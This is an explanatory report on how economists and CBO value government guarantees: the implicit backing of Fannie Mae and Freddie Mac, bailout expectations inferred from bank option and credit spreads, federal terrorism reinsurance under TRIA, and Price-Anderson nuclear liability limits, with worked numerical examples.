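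Lucas and McDonald therefore simulated 50,000 possible futures over ten and twenty years. In the simulations, the companies could add debt more easily than reduce it, and the value of their assets could fall suddenly. When assets dropped to 101% of liabilities, asset volatility quadrupled. With these assumptions, a fair premium at the end of 2005 was 20 to 30 basis points a year. Their abstract for the same work gives 15 to 20 basis points and a present value of about $20 billion. Their 2006 model had put the cost over 25 years at $28 billion.

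After an accounting scandal at Fannie Mae and a wave of losses on subprime mortgages, Lucas and McDonald tested weaker starting conditions in the 2010 version. They found that the fair premium rose rapidly as the companies' debt grew relative to their assets.

Share prices are hard to use here because they included the value of the guarantee itself. If Passmore's median estimate was right, about $79 billion of the companies' $119 billion market value came from government backing, leaving $40 billion, or less than 3% of their debt. An analyst who treated the full $119 billion as a cushion of real assets would have overestimated what the government could recover after a failure. Lucas and McDonald accounted for this by letting the value of future guarantees affect when a company defaults, but not what its creditors recover.

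The value of future guarantees also gives owners a reason to avoid default. Suppose a company owes $100, its assets are worth $99, and access to cheap borrowing in later years is worth another $3 to its owners. They would gain by putting in the $1 needed to pay its debt. The owners of a similar firm without a guarantee would default, and its lenders would lose $1. That firm's interest rate includes a charge for such losses, so the gap in borrowing rates overstates what the guarantee costs taxpayers. Lucas and McDonald could not say by how much, because many of the comparison firms were banks that also had valuable deposit insurance to protect.

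### The chance that capital runs out

Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag produced by far the lowest estimate in a 2002 study for Fannie Mae. According to Lucas and McDonald, who class it as an option-pricing study, the three concluded that the implicit guarantee cost the government no more than $200 million.

A simple stress calculation shows how such a small number can arise. The analyst simulates bad outcomes for house prices and interest rates, finds the share of simulations in which losses use up the company's capital, and multiplies that share by the cost of a failure. If a failure would cost $100 billion and occurs in 0.2% of the simulations, the expected cost is $200 million.

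The accuracy of the result depends on the range of simulated outcomes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulations leave out a nationwide housing crash, and that in that case the true chance of failure is 20%. The overall chance of failure becomes 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.2%, and the expected cost rises to $1.2 billion. This still excludes the charge for market risk, which would be large because a housing crash severe enough to ruin both companies would probably come with a recession.

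### Why the estimates are so far apart

Passmore's range is roughly 600 to 900 times the $200 million ceiling. The estimates answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Estimate | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Phaup | Benefit to shareholders and borrowers from one year's new business, 2000 | $10.6 billion |
| Passmore | Benefit to shareholders and borrowers over 25 years, including growth | $122–182 billion |
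| Lucas and McDonald, 2006 model | Market value of taxpayers' default losses over 25 years | $28 billion |
| Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag | Cost to the government of covering failures | At most $0.2 billion |

The benefit can exceed the cost to taxpayers because some privileges lower borrowing rates without adding to default losses. For example, a rule that lets banks hold unlimited amounts of a company's bonds raises demand for those bonds whether or not the company ever fails. Lucas and Phaup deliberately left expected default losses out of their study. Adding them to the borrowing advantage would have counted much of the protection twice.

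The annual estimates are much closer together than the totals. On $1.4 trillion of debt, a fair premium of 20 to 30 basis points comes to $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion a year, compared with Passmore's $5.6 billion. The 2006 total came from an earlier version of the option model, so this comparison can't fully explain the gap between $28 billion and Passmore's range. But it suggests that the choice between measuring borrowing rates and modeling default matters less than the totals imply. Deborah Lucas worked on both kinds of estimate, so the difference probably isn't due only to disagreement between rival researchers.

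The $200 million estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. As a one-time cost on $1.4 trillion of debt, it comes to about 1.4 basis points, less than a tenth of what Lucas and McDonald considered a fair premium for one year. Unless liquidity and the other privileges explained nearly the whole gap in interest rates, lenders would have been giving up billions of dollars in interest every year for protection worth almost nothing.

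### The guarantee after the takeover

In July 2008 Congress authorized the Treasury to put money into the companies, which CBO estimated would cost $25 billion. Two months later the government used that power and placed both companies in conservatorship, a form of federal control.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship in 2026. CBO counts their guarantees as federal commitments because the government retains "operational control and effective ownership", but the Administration still does not count them that way. The two have disagreed about this since the takeover, and CBO reported that their first ten-year budget projections for the companies were quite different as a result.

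CBO estimates that the $1.0 trillion of guarantees it expects in 2027 will have a fair-value cost of $3.9 billion, or about 0.4% of the guaranteed amount. If the mortgages last seven years on average, the companies would have to charge roughly 7 basis points a year more than they are expected to in order to break even.

Returning the companies to private owners would require a decision about who pays for government support and how much. Lucas and Phaup mention that the government could recover some of the value of that support from shareholders by charging the companies a fee or making financial firms bid for their charters. They also suggest limiting how many mortgages the companies may hold. A flat fee would reward a company for taking on more debt, much as a flat deposit insurance premium rewards risky banks. If the government charged nothing and again denied that it stood behind the companies,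 investors would have reason to doubt the denial because it rescued them in 2008.

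## Inferring a sector-wide guarantee from option prices

To value the implicit guarantee of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, researchers needed a similar company without government backing, and they probably never found one. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) avoided this problem by comparing the prices of two kinds of insurance on the same banks during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. An investor who feared a crash in bank shares could buy a separate put option on each bank or one put on an index of them all. If investors expect the government to save the banking sector as a whole but not every bank in it, the index put should be unusually cheap compared with the separate puts.

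These are puts on shares, so the comparison measures protection for shareholders. Governments usually rescue banks to protect depositors and other creditors. Kelly and colleagues argue that shareholders can benefit too, partly because nobody knows in advance how regulators will handle the failure of a large bank.

### Two ways to insure the same banks

A put on one bank pays if that bank's shares fall far enough, even if every other bank prospers. In an index, gains at healthy banks offset the losses at weak ones. If the strikes add up to the same total, the basket of separate puts therefore always pays at least as much as the index put:

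Σ w_j × max(0, K_j − S_j) ≥ max(0, K_index − Σ w_j × S_j)

Here w_j is the number of bank j's shares in the index, K_j is the strike of its put, S_j is its share price when the options expire, and K_index is the sum of w_j × K_j. Because the basket never pays less, it should never cost less. Kelly and colleagues divide the difference in price by the amount insured:

put spread = (price of basket − price of index put) ÷ K_index

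Suppose an index consists of two banks, each worth $100. A put on each bank has a strike of $80, and a put on the index has a strike of $160. The risk-neutral probability that both banks fall to $40 is 5%, and otherwise neither falls below $80. The interest rate is zero. If both banks fall, the two separate puts pay $40 each, and the index put pays $160 − $80 = $80. The pair of bank puts therefore costs 5% × $80 = $4, the same as the index put.

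Now suppose investors expect the government to hold the banks' combined value at $140 in a crash but let one bank fall to $40. The other bank is then worth $100, and its put pays nothing.

| | Basket payout in a crash | Index payout in a crash | Basket price | Index price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue expected | $80 | $80 | $4 | $4 |
| Rescue expected | $40 | $20 | $2 | $1 |

The basket's price falls by half and the index put's by three-quarters. The $1 difference is a spread of about 0.6 cents per dollar insured.

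The guarantee is worth more than this difference. The government would have to add $60 to raise the banks' combined value from $80 to $140, and a 5% chance of paying $60 is worth $3. The guarantee lowers the price of the index put by the same $3. But an analyst can observe only the prices of $2 and $1, so estimating the $3 requires a model of what the index put would have cost without the guarantee.

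A spread can also appear without a guarantee. If the only danger were a 5% chance that one bank would fall to $40 while the other stayed at $100, the basket would again cost $2 and the index put $1. To distinguish this case from an expected rescue, an analyst has to find out how much of the risk the banks share.

### The spread during the crisis

Kelly and colleagues used daily prices from January 2003 to June 2009 for options on nine exchange-traded funds, each holding the shares of one sector of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They compared these options with options on the individual S&P 500 stocks. Their main results are for one-year options with strike prices far enough from the current price that the options had roughly a 25% chance of paying out.

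The table shows average spreads in cents per dollar insured. Call options, which pay when prices rise, serve as a comparison because a limit on losses should affect them much less.

| | Before August 2007 | August 2007 to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial puts | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Puts in other sectors | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Financial calls | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Calls in other sectors | 2.4 | 2.9 |

On March 9, 2009, the put spread for financial companies reached 12.4 cents, or 69% of the cost of the index put. Before the crisis it had never exceeded 3.3 cents.

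Greater volatility could explain some of this increase, but greater correlation should have offset that effect. If every bank has volatility σ and any two banks have correlation ρ, an index of many banks has volatility √ρ × σ. For one-year puts with strikes 20% below the current price and an interest rate of zero, the Black–Scholes formula gives a spread of 2.6 cents when each bank's volatility is 30% and the correlation is 0.5. Doubling the banks' volatility raises the spread to 6.9 cents. If the correlation also rises to 0.8, the spread drops to 2.5 cents, because the index is then almost as volatile as the banks in it.

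Volatility rose during the crisis, and the average correlation between financial shares rose from 0.49 to 0.67, with a peak of 0.84. Kelly and colleagues put each day's correlation, and volatility inferred from call prices, into the Black–Scholes formula, which predicted a rise of 1.3 cents in the average put spread. The actual rise was 3.2 cents. A model that allowed for sudden jumps in share prices came closer to matching the high price of puts before the crisis, but it explained no more of the rise in the spread.

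They then added a government guarantee to the jump model by setting a floor under the financial index. The best-fitting floor prevented the index from losing more than 36% in a year. With this floor, the model predicted that the put spread would rise 2.8 cents, close to the actual 3.2. Adding a floor produced a statistically significant improvement in only one other sector, consumer discretionary, which included the carmakers that the government rescued. The improvement there was less than 40% as large as in the financial sector.

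The estimated floor doesn't match what happened to bank shares. Two successive annual losses of 36% would have amounted to a 59% loss, but the financial fund lost 83.4% in the 20 months after its peak in June 2007. Investors may have expected more help than shareholders received. Kelly and colleagues also tested a fixed floor of $6 for the fund's price and got broadly similar results, but they chose $6 knowing that the price had fallen no lower than $6.18.

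### The $282 billion subsidy

To estimate the subsidy to shareholders, Kelly and colleagues removed the floor from their fitted model and left the underlying risks unchanged. The average cost of the index put rose from 7.2 to 26.6 cents per dollar insured, so the guarantee had lowered it by 19.4 cents, or 73%. They converted this difference into dollars:

subsidy = 0.194 × (strike ÷ index price) × market value of financial shares

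The result averaged $282 billion, or 16.4% of the value of the shares. Those figures imply that the shares were worth about $1.7 trillion and that the strike was about 15% below the index price.

The article is unclear about which period this average covers. Its introduction describes it as an average over the whole sample, but its conclusion describes it as an average for the financial crisis. The 7.2-cent cost is closer to what the model would give for the whole sample, because the model's average cost during the crisis was 12.2 cents.

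The $282 billion is the value to shareholders of one year's insurance against a crash. It excludes the benefit to creditors and isn't a forecast of government spending. The estimate depends heavily on the losses the banks would have suffered without a rescue. If investors expect the government to stop losses at 36%, option prices contain little information about how much further shares would otherwise fall.

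The estimated value of the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of model. An earlier version of the study, *Too-Systemic-To-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2011), reported almost the same peak spread, 12.5 cents, but its model attributed as much as half of the financial sector's value to the guarantee. The option data are therefore much stronger evidence of an unusual spread than of any particular dollar value for the subsidy.

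### Government announcements and the technology crash

If the spread reflected hopes of a rescue, it should have changed when the government announced its plans. Kelly and colleagues chose seven announcements that they expected to raise shareholders' hopes and seven to lower them. They subtracted from the spread what their jump model predicted without a guarantee, and compared the remainder with other sectors. In the five days after encouraging announcements, the financial spread rose by an average of 0.75 cents, or 31% of its average level, and after discouraging ones it fell by 0.89 cents, or 38%.

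The largest increase, 2.9 cents, followed the March 3, 2009 launch of a lending program to revive the market for securities backed by loans. The largest fall came after October 14, 2008, when the Treasury announced that it would buy up to $250 billion of banks' preferred stock. Kelly and colleagues counted this announcement as discouraging because the purchases diluted existing shareholders, although they made the banks' creditors safer.

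These results fit an expected rescue of shareholders, but the fourteen announcements provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several came within days of each other. For example, the House of Representatives rejected a bank bailout on September 29, 2008 and approved a revised one on October 3, so the five trading days after the first vote included the second.

The technology crash of the early 2000s is a useful comparison because investors had no obvious reason to expect a government rescue. The technology fund lost 82.3% of its value, almost the same share as the financial fund later lost. The average put spread for technology companies was 5.6 cents, wider than the financial sector's average during its crisis. But the Black–Scholes formula predicted 6.1 cents, given the volatility and correlation of technology shares, so ordinary risk explained the whole spread. A crash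 in one sector can therefore produce a wide spread without a guarantee.

Differences between banks also fit the idea that some had more government support than others. After adjusting for volatility and debt, Kelly and colleagues found that during the crisis, puts on the largest tenth of financial companies cost about half a cent less per dollar insured than puts on the rest. Before the crisis, there was almost no difference. Insurance against default on the companies' debt had a similar discount for larger companies.

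### Other explanations for the spread

Investors may become more risk-averse in a crisis, but this should narrow the spread. They would pay more for protection against a crash in the whole sector, while the price of risks confined to one bank would hardly change because investors can diversify them away. When Kelly and colleagues raised risk aversion from zero to a high level in the jump model, the predicted rise in the put spread fell from 1.2 cents to 0.3 cents.

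Buyers might also have paid less for the index put because they doubted that the seller could honor it after a financial collapse. Kelly and colleagues reply that a clearing house guaranteed these options and required sellers to post more collateral as prices moved. The spread also widened after the announcements that signaled a likely rescue. If buyers had been worried about sellers defaulting, that news should have made sellers look safer, raised the price of the index put and narrowed the spread.

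Restrictions on short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less) could have raised the price of puts on individual banks. Investors who couldn't sell short might have bought puts instead, and the sellers of those puts would have found it harder to hedge. But the broad ban lasted only from September 19 to October 8, 2008, and it exempted options market makers. Fees for borrowing financial shares had almost no correlation with changes in the spread.

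Illiquidity is also an unlikely explanation. Financial index puts became easier to trade during the crisis, both in absolute terms and compared with puts on individual banks, which should have raised their price. The spread remained wide even when Kelly and colleagues used the least favorable combination of buying and selling prices. Calls were about as easy to trade as puts, but their spread barely changed.

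*The leverage effect and the basket-index put spread* (2019) raised a more serious challenge. It argues that models should start from the value of a bank's assets and derive the behavior of its shares from that. As a bank's shares lose value, its debt becomes larger relative to its equity, and the shares become more volatile. If a bank has $100 of assets and $90 of debt, a 5% fall in its assets cuts its equity from $10 to $5. At a constant asset volatility of 5%, share volatility rises from roughly 50% to 95%. This makes very large losses on the shares more likely and raises the price of puts.

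The effect is stronger for individual banks than for the index, so it widens the spread even without a guarantee. A plausible reason is that one bank can lose nearly all its equity while the average bank is still some way from insolvency. The 2019 study reports that differences in this effect over time and between companies explain option prices well.

The leverage effect could also explain some of the evidence from announcements. The five trading days after March 3, 2009 included the spread's peak on March 9, and the financial fund reached its lowest price that month. The increase of 2.9 cents may therefore reflect falling share prices as well as hopes of a rescue. The technology crash doesn't rule out the leverage effect, because banks typically have far more debt relative to their assets than technology companies do. There may still have been a guarantee, but the $282 billion estimate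 is less reliable because the leverage effect may have caused some of the spread that Kelly and colleagues attributed to the government.

### Newer estimates from bank debt

Bank debt gives a more direct measure of whether investors expect the government to protect creditors. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated the chance of a rescue for six of the largest US banks. Their model combined financial statements with the prices of the banks' debt, shares and options. A simplified version of the relationship is:

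credit spread ≈ chance of insolvency × chance of no rescue × creditors' loss without a rescue

Suppose a bank has a 1% risk-neutral chance of becoming insolvent in a year, and its creditors would then lose half their money without a rescue. If the chance of a rescue is 95%, the fair spread before any charge for liquidity is 1% × 5% × 50%, or 2.5 basis points. Even a fall in that chance to 80% would quadruple creditors' expected losses and raise the spread to 10 basis points.

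According to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the estimated chance of no rescue rose from about 5% before the crisis to around 10% afterwards and eventually to as much as 20%. Berndt and colleagues found that the banks' cost of borrowing from investors other than depositors rose by about 170% after adjusting for the risk of insolvency. Investors still expected a rescue with an average probability of about 87%.

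New rules after 2008 gave regulators ways to make creditors bear more of the losses when a large bank fails. In *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note for the French business school EDHEC, Duffie cautions that governments may lack the resolve to do so when an important bank next approaches failure. The estimates measure what investors believe governments will do, and investors could turn out to be wrong when a bank actually fails.

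Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, reached a similar conclusion by combining puts on bank shares with credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. Put prices indicate the chance of default, and swap prices indicate that chance multiplied by creditors' expected loss in a default. Dividing the second by the first gives the expected loss, which was about 10% before the crisis, rose to roughly 40% in 2007–2009 and was still around 20% in 2020.

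A higher expected loss could mean that investors expected fewer rescues, or that failed banks' assets would be worth less. Falasconi used a model of banks' borrowing decisions to tell these apart. If a rescue becomes less likely, banks face higher interest rates and borrow less, so their credit spreads rise while their chance of default falls. If their assets become riskier, both spreads and the chance of default rise. After 2010, spreads rose by 34 basis points. Falasconi estimated that lower expectations of rescue added 28 basis points and weaker assets added 18, while stricter capital rules took off 12.

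Falasconi's measure of default risk assumes that a default wipes out shareholders even when the government rescues creditors. If shareholders also expect help, as Kelly and colleagues argue, puts on bank shares will understate the chance of default. Dividing by too low a probability then overstates creditors' expected loss. As a result, a guarantee for shareholders could make it look as if creditors have none.

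### How an expected rescue distorts market prices

Kelly and colleagues warn that an expected rescue lowers the prices analysts use to measure risk. In the two-bank example, the index put costs $4 when the chance of a crash is 5% and investors expect no rescue. Suppose the chance of a crash doubles to 10%, and investors come to expect the government to hold the banks' combined value at $140. The index put now pays only $20 in a crash, so its price falls to 10% × $20 = $2.

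An analyst who ignored the expected rescue would assume a payout of $80 and infer from the $2 price that the chance of a crash was 2.5%. The analyst would conclude that the risk had halved, when it had actually doubled. The value of the government's commitment would have risen from zero to 10% × $60 = $6.

The same problem affects methods that infer the volatility of a bank's assets from its shares, or its chance of default from its credit spread. An analyst can correct for an expected rescue only by estimating how likely it is and how much it would pay, which are the unknowns in valuing an implicit guarantee. A government that based its fee on the price of the index put would halve the fee just as its risk rose.

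## Estimating the subsidy in terrorism reinsurance

Since 2002, the US government has offered a guarantee against terrorist attacks in the form of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. To value it, analysts have to model the distribution of losses from possible attacks, because terrorism has no equivalent of the share and bond prices that show how likely investors think a bank or pension sponsor is to fail.

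The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused about $44 billion of insured losses in 2014 dollars, according to CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* (January 2015). Reinsurers bore most of that cost and then almost stopped covering terrorism. Insurers cut back their own coverage, and Congress feared that developers in high-risk areas could not finance new buildings. It passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). The act requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to their commercial customers and commits the government to paying part of any large loss, without charging insurers in advance.

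### The terms of the guarantee

Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement to Congress on behalf of GAO, describes the current terms.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury Secretary must certify the event as an act of terrorism |
| Trigger | Insured losses must exceed $200 million |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines of business |
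| Federal share | The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Annual cap | Federal payments stop once the industry's insured losses reach $100 billion |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policyholders |

The program expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, and on September 28 the Senate unanimously passed its own extension to that year. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that the bills differ, so the two chambers still had to agree on one text. The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029, according to *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (Legal Newsline, 2026). The increase would hardly change the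 federal cost as long as the $200 million trigger remains.

A large loss does not guarantee certification. Naamane explains that a cyberattack might not qualify if it endangers no one, if the attackers only want money, or if the damaged servers are abroad. An estimator therefore needs both the probability that an attack happens and the probability that the Secretary would certify it.

### One claim and its recoupment

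Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion of premiums in eligible lines last year and now owes $1.2 billion in claims from a certified attack. Its deductible is 20% of those premiums, or $200 million. It also pays 20% of the remaining $1 billion, so it pays $400 million in total and the government pays the other $800 million.

To work out how much to recover, the Treasury then takes the smaller of the industry's total insured losses and the aggregate retention, and subtracts the losses insurers have covered themselves. It must collect 140% of the difference. The aggregate retention is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, and was about $53 billion for 2025.

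If the attack affected only this insurer, the difference is $1.2 billion − $400 million = $800 million, and the surcharges come to $1.12 billion.

| | Cost before recoupment ($ millions) | Cost after recoupment ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 400 | 400 |
| Government | 800 | −320 |
| Later policyholders | 0 | 1,120 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Lower tax revenue offsets most of the government's apparent gain of $320 million, because surcharges reduce private income and therefore income and payroll taxes. CBO put this offset at 24.5% of the surcharges for 2022, which would leave $846 million of net revenue, or $46 million more than the government paid. If the money arrives two years after the claim, its present value at a 4% discount rate is $782 million, and the government loses $18 million.

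The surcharge applies to all buyers of commercial property and casualty insurance, including businesses without terrorism coverage. A retention of $53 billion implies about $265 billion of yearly premiums. Recovering $1.12 billion in one year would therefore add about 0.4%, or $420 on a policy that costs $100,000. The owner of a landmark tower would pay the same rate as a warehouse owner in a small town. CBO points out that spreading the cost this way weakens high-risk businesses' incentive to protect themselves.

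### Losses above the retention

For larger attacks, taxpayers bear part of the cost. InsuranceNewsNet's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* (2022), a reprint of a CBO report, compares two scenarios with $50.4 billion of insured losses, when the retention was $42.7 billion. In one, the losses fall on a small group of insurers; in the other, they are spread across many, so more deductibles apply. The last two rows of the table add the 40% markup and the 24.5% tax offset to CBO's figures.

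| $ billions | Localized attacks | Widespread attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Government pays | 31.2 | 13.3 |
| Amount to recoup, before the markup | 23.5 | 5.6 |
| Federal payments above the retention | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Surcharges at 140% | 32.9 | 7.8 |
| Government's net cost | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The government initially pays more than twice as much after the localized attacks, but its final cost is lower because it collects the markup on a larger amount.

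The retention therefore affects taxpayers more than the terms that determine who pays first. Naamane describes a GAO test of a $50 billion loss under the 2014 rules, when the retention was $27.5 billion. After recoupment, the government's share was $23 billion. Raising the retention to $35 billion reduced that share to $15 billion. For a similar reduction, Congress would have had to raise the deductible from 20% to more than 35% of premiums. Raising insurers' share of losses above the deductible made no difference, because the Treasury would have recovered that money from policyholders anyway.

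### From a catastrophe model to a price

A catastrophe model starts with a list of possible attacks, each with a target, a weapon and an annual probability. It estimates the damage, injuries and lost business from each attack and matches these losses to the insurance policies in force. The estimator then applies the program's terms to each loss and weights the results by probability. CBO uses the same basic method, with a wide range of scenarios for the frequency and size of attacks.

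The following example uses invented probabilities and losses, with the 2025 retention of $53 billion.

| | Small attack | Medium attack | Very large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Insured losses ($ billions) | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Affected insurers' deductibles ($ billions) | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Government pays ($ billions) | 3.2 | 24.0 | 60.0 |
| Surcharges minus lost taxes ($ billions) | 3.4 | 25.4 | 13.7 |
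| Government's net gain or loss ($ billions) | +0.2 | +1.4 | −46.3 |

The government's average payment is 5% × $3.2 billion + 1% × $24 billion + 0.05% × $60 billion, or $430 million a year. Average net revenue from surcharges is also about $430 million. If all the surcharges arrive within the budget period, the official cost of the program is about zero.

A private reinsurer would charge much more than zero for the same coverage, because it cannot tax policyholders after an attack. It would have to charge at least $430 million a year to cover its average payments, plus enough to compensate shareholders for risking the capital needed to pay for a very large attack. If it needs $20 billion of capital and shareholders require 6% a year more than that capital earns in safe investments, this adds $1.2 billion, for a total price of $1.63 billion a year. At that price, a seven-year extension would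 give insurers coverage worth about $11.4 billion before discounting, while adding almost nothing to projected deficits.

Some of the extra $1.2 billion pays for keeping capital available, which a government does not have to do, rather than for market risk. CBO considers fair-value estimates less useful for flood and crop insurance, which have little market risk. Terrorism insurance probably has more, since a $100 billion attack could also depress share prices. If investors priced the very large attack as if it were three times as likely as it is, the government's position after surcharges would have a market cost of $47 million a year. That figure measures the risk left with taxpayers, while the $1.63 billion measures what insurers receive without paying for it in advance.

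### What the premium might be

The guarantee itself makes its market price hard to observe. CBO explains that private reinsurers cannot compete with free federal coverage, so few sell anything similar. In the first part of its report, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, CBO adds that insurers charge much more for risks that are hard to estimate. Coverage for cyberattacks typically costs several times as much as coverage for other risks.

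GAO's 2025 statement does not estimate a premium for the federal coverage. It repeats the Treasury's finding that terrorism insurance is generally available and affordable, but that finding is about what businesses pay their insurers. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* puts those payments at $3.7 billion in 2019, about 1.7% of all premiums in the eligible lines. These premiums pay for the losses that insurers keep, so they do not measure the federal subsidy.

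CBO reports that the United Kingdom's terrorism reinsurance program charged insurers 10% of the premiums they collected and later raised this to 50%. Those rates would raise $370 million or $1.85 billion a year if applied to the $3.7 billion that US insurers collected in 2019. The UK program has different terms, so this is only a rough guide, but the fivefold increase shows how uncertain a fair price is, even when a government charges for its guarantee.

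Australia's program buys private reinsurance for part of its coverage, which gives it a market price to work from. The US flood insurance program does the same. In 2022 it paid $61 million in first-year premiums for up to $450 million of coverage through catastrophe bonds, which let the government keep investors' money if a specified disaster occurs. That was almost 14 cents a year per dollar of coverage. A similar purchase for terrorism would show what investors charge to cover one band of losses, but extending that price to the whole guarantee would still require a catastrophe model.

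### CBO's estimates since 2005

CBO's estimates changed from costs to savings between 2007 and 2014.

| Estimate | Federal spending ($ billions) | Net effect on the deficit ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year extension, 2005 law | 1.5 over 10 years | About 0.8 cost over 10 years |
| House bill to expand the program, September 2007 | 10.4 over 10 years | 8.4 cost over 10 years |
| Seven-year extension, 2007 law | 7.7 in total | About 1 cost in total |
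| Six-year extension, 2014 bill | 3.0 over 10 years | 0.45 saving over 10 years |
| Extension enacted in January 2015 | 3.1 over 10 years | About 0.4 saving over 10 years |
| Budget projection for 2022–2032, May 2022 | 5.9 | 0.9 saving |

The estimate for the 2005 law depends on the budget period. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that CBO expected $720 million of extra revenue within ten years but $1.6 billion of surcharges eventually, slightly more than the $1.5 billion of spending. The estimate for the House bill comes from *CBO Estimate Finds Terrorism Insurance Expansion Would Cost Taxpayers Tens of Billions* (2007) by the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the bill. The bill would have greatly expanded the program. The estimate for the 2015 extension comes from *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* (Torregrosa, Beider and Willie, 2015).

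Part of the change from costs to savings came from lower estimates of the risk. CBO said in 2015 that its estimates of expected losses had fallen since 2007, as had those of some commercial modelers. For 2015, it put the average insured losses covered by the program at $2.1 billion before insurers paid their share, though a typical year would have no losses.

But CBO estimated that the 2014 bill's saving of $450 million would have become a cost of about $900 million if surcharges had collected 100% of the recoverable amount instead of 140%. Allowing ten years after an attack to collect the surcharges would have raised the cost within the budget period by about $1 billion but left the cost over all years roughly the same. Neither change affects the probability of an attack or the value of the coverage to an insurer.

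These estimates also assume that a future Congress will let the Treasury collect the surcharges after a disaster. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020) warns that the government could face a net cost if an attack leads Congress to change the rules. In the invented example, a 50% chance that Congress cancels the surcharges after a medium attack would add $127 million a year to the government's cost. Beider and Torregrosa reached the same conclusions in a journal article that year, *The Federal Government as Insurer of Last Resort for Terrorism Risk*, but both worked at CBO, so the article does not independently confirm the agency's estimates.

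### The frequency of attacks

The probability of an attack is the weakest input. PropertyCasualty360's *Feds See TRIA 10-Year Cost as $1.5 Billion* (2006) reported that CBO, in its estimate for the 2005 extension, acknowledged there was "no reliable way to predict how much insured damage terrorists might cause" in a given year. Engineers can test how a building responds to a blast, but not how often someone will try to bomb it, so modelers rely on the judgment of terrorism specialists.

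The estimate also depends on how those judgments are combined. Suppose one specialist expects a medium attack once in 50 years and another expects one in 200. Their annual probabilities, 2% and 0.5%, average 1.25%. Averaging the intervals instead gives once in 125 years, or 0.8%. Averaging the probabilities therefore makes the expected payment for medium attacks 56% higher. A record of 24 years without a medium attack is also weak evidence about the annual probability, since the chance of such a record is 79% if that probability is 1% and 62% if it is 2%.

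Terrorists also adapt to what governments and businesses do. Stronger security at one building may lead attackers to another target or a different weapon, whereas a sea wall does not divert a hurricane to another town. An estimator who lowers the probability of an attack on the protected building may therefore have to raise it elsewhere. Foiled plots are also hard to interpret, because they are evidence both that people want to attack and that the police can stop them.

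The next table changes the attack probabilities in the invented example and leaves everything else the same.

| Assumption | Average federal payments ($ millions a year) | Average surcharges minus lost taxes ($ millions a year) | Net federal cost ($ millions a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 430 | 430 | 0 |
| All attacks twice as likely | 860 | 859 | 1 |
| Very large attack once in 500 years | 520 | 450 | 70 |
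| Very large attack once in 200 years | 700 | 492 | 208 |

Doubling every probability hardly changes the budget estimate, because payments and surcharges both double, but it would add at least $430 million a year to a private reinsurer's price. The budget estimate is much more sensitive to the probability of the very large attack, the only event whose cost the surcharges would not cover. There is also less evidence about that probability than about any of the others.

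The $100 billion cap makes the estimate less sensitive to how destructive the worst attacks would be. CBO cites estimates that a nuclear attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of losses, particularly through workers' compensation policies, which generally cannot exclude such attacks. By law, the government's payments would stop at the cap. Congress might well provide more help after such an attack, but CBO's estimates for insurance programs do not include emergency aid.

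## Pricing indemnities for nuclear plants and space launches

Two US government programs limit what nuclear plant operators and space launch companies could owe after a disaster. In both, the government relies on engineers' calculations of how a reactor might overheat or a rocket might break apart, whereas nobody can calculate how often terrorists will attack. Both programs cover few operators and have had almost no large claims.

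### The layers of nuclear liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to the economist Anthony Heyes, writing in Regulation in 2002, the operator's private insurance then paid for the first $200 million of damage outside the plant. The operators of all 103 US reactors shared any damage above that equally, up to about $88 million per reactor. This capped the industry's total liability at about $9.3 billion. By 2008, the private layer had risen to $300 million and the overall cap to about $10 billion.

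Under the 2002 terms, an accident that caused $2 billion of damage would have cost insurers $200 million and the operators about $17.5 million per reactor. After a $100 billion accident, insurers and operators would have paid a total of $9.3 billion, and the remaining $90.7 billion would have fallen on the victims, or on taxpayers if Congress decided to help.

The government also charged each plant an indemnity fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed rate. Trout (2024), who proposes a similar program for AI developers in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that this fee gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely.

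### From a premium to a catastrophe

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred the value of the liability limit from what insurers charged for the first $160 million of coverage. They combined those premiums with an official estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident, and fitted a curve to estimate the probability of every other size of loss. They valued the limit at $60 million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) when it was $560 million, as it was until 1982, and at $22 million per reactor-year after Congress raised it to $7 billion in 1988.

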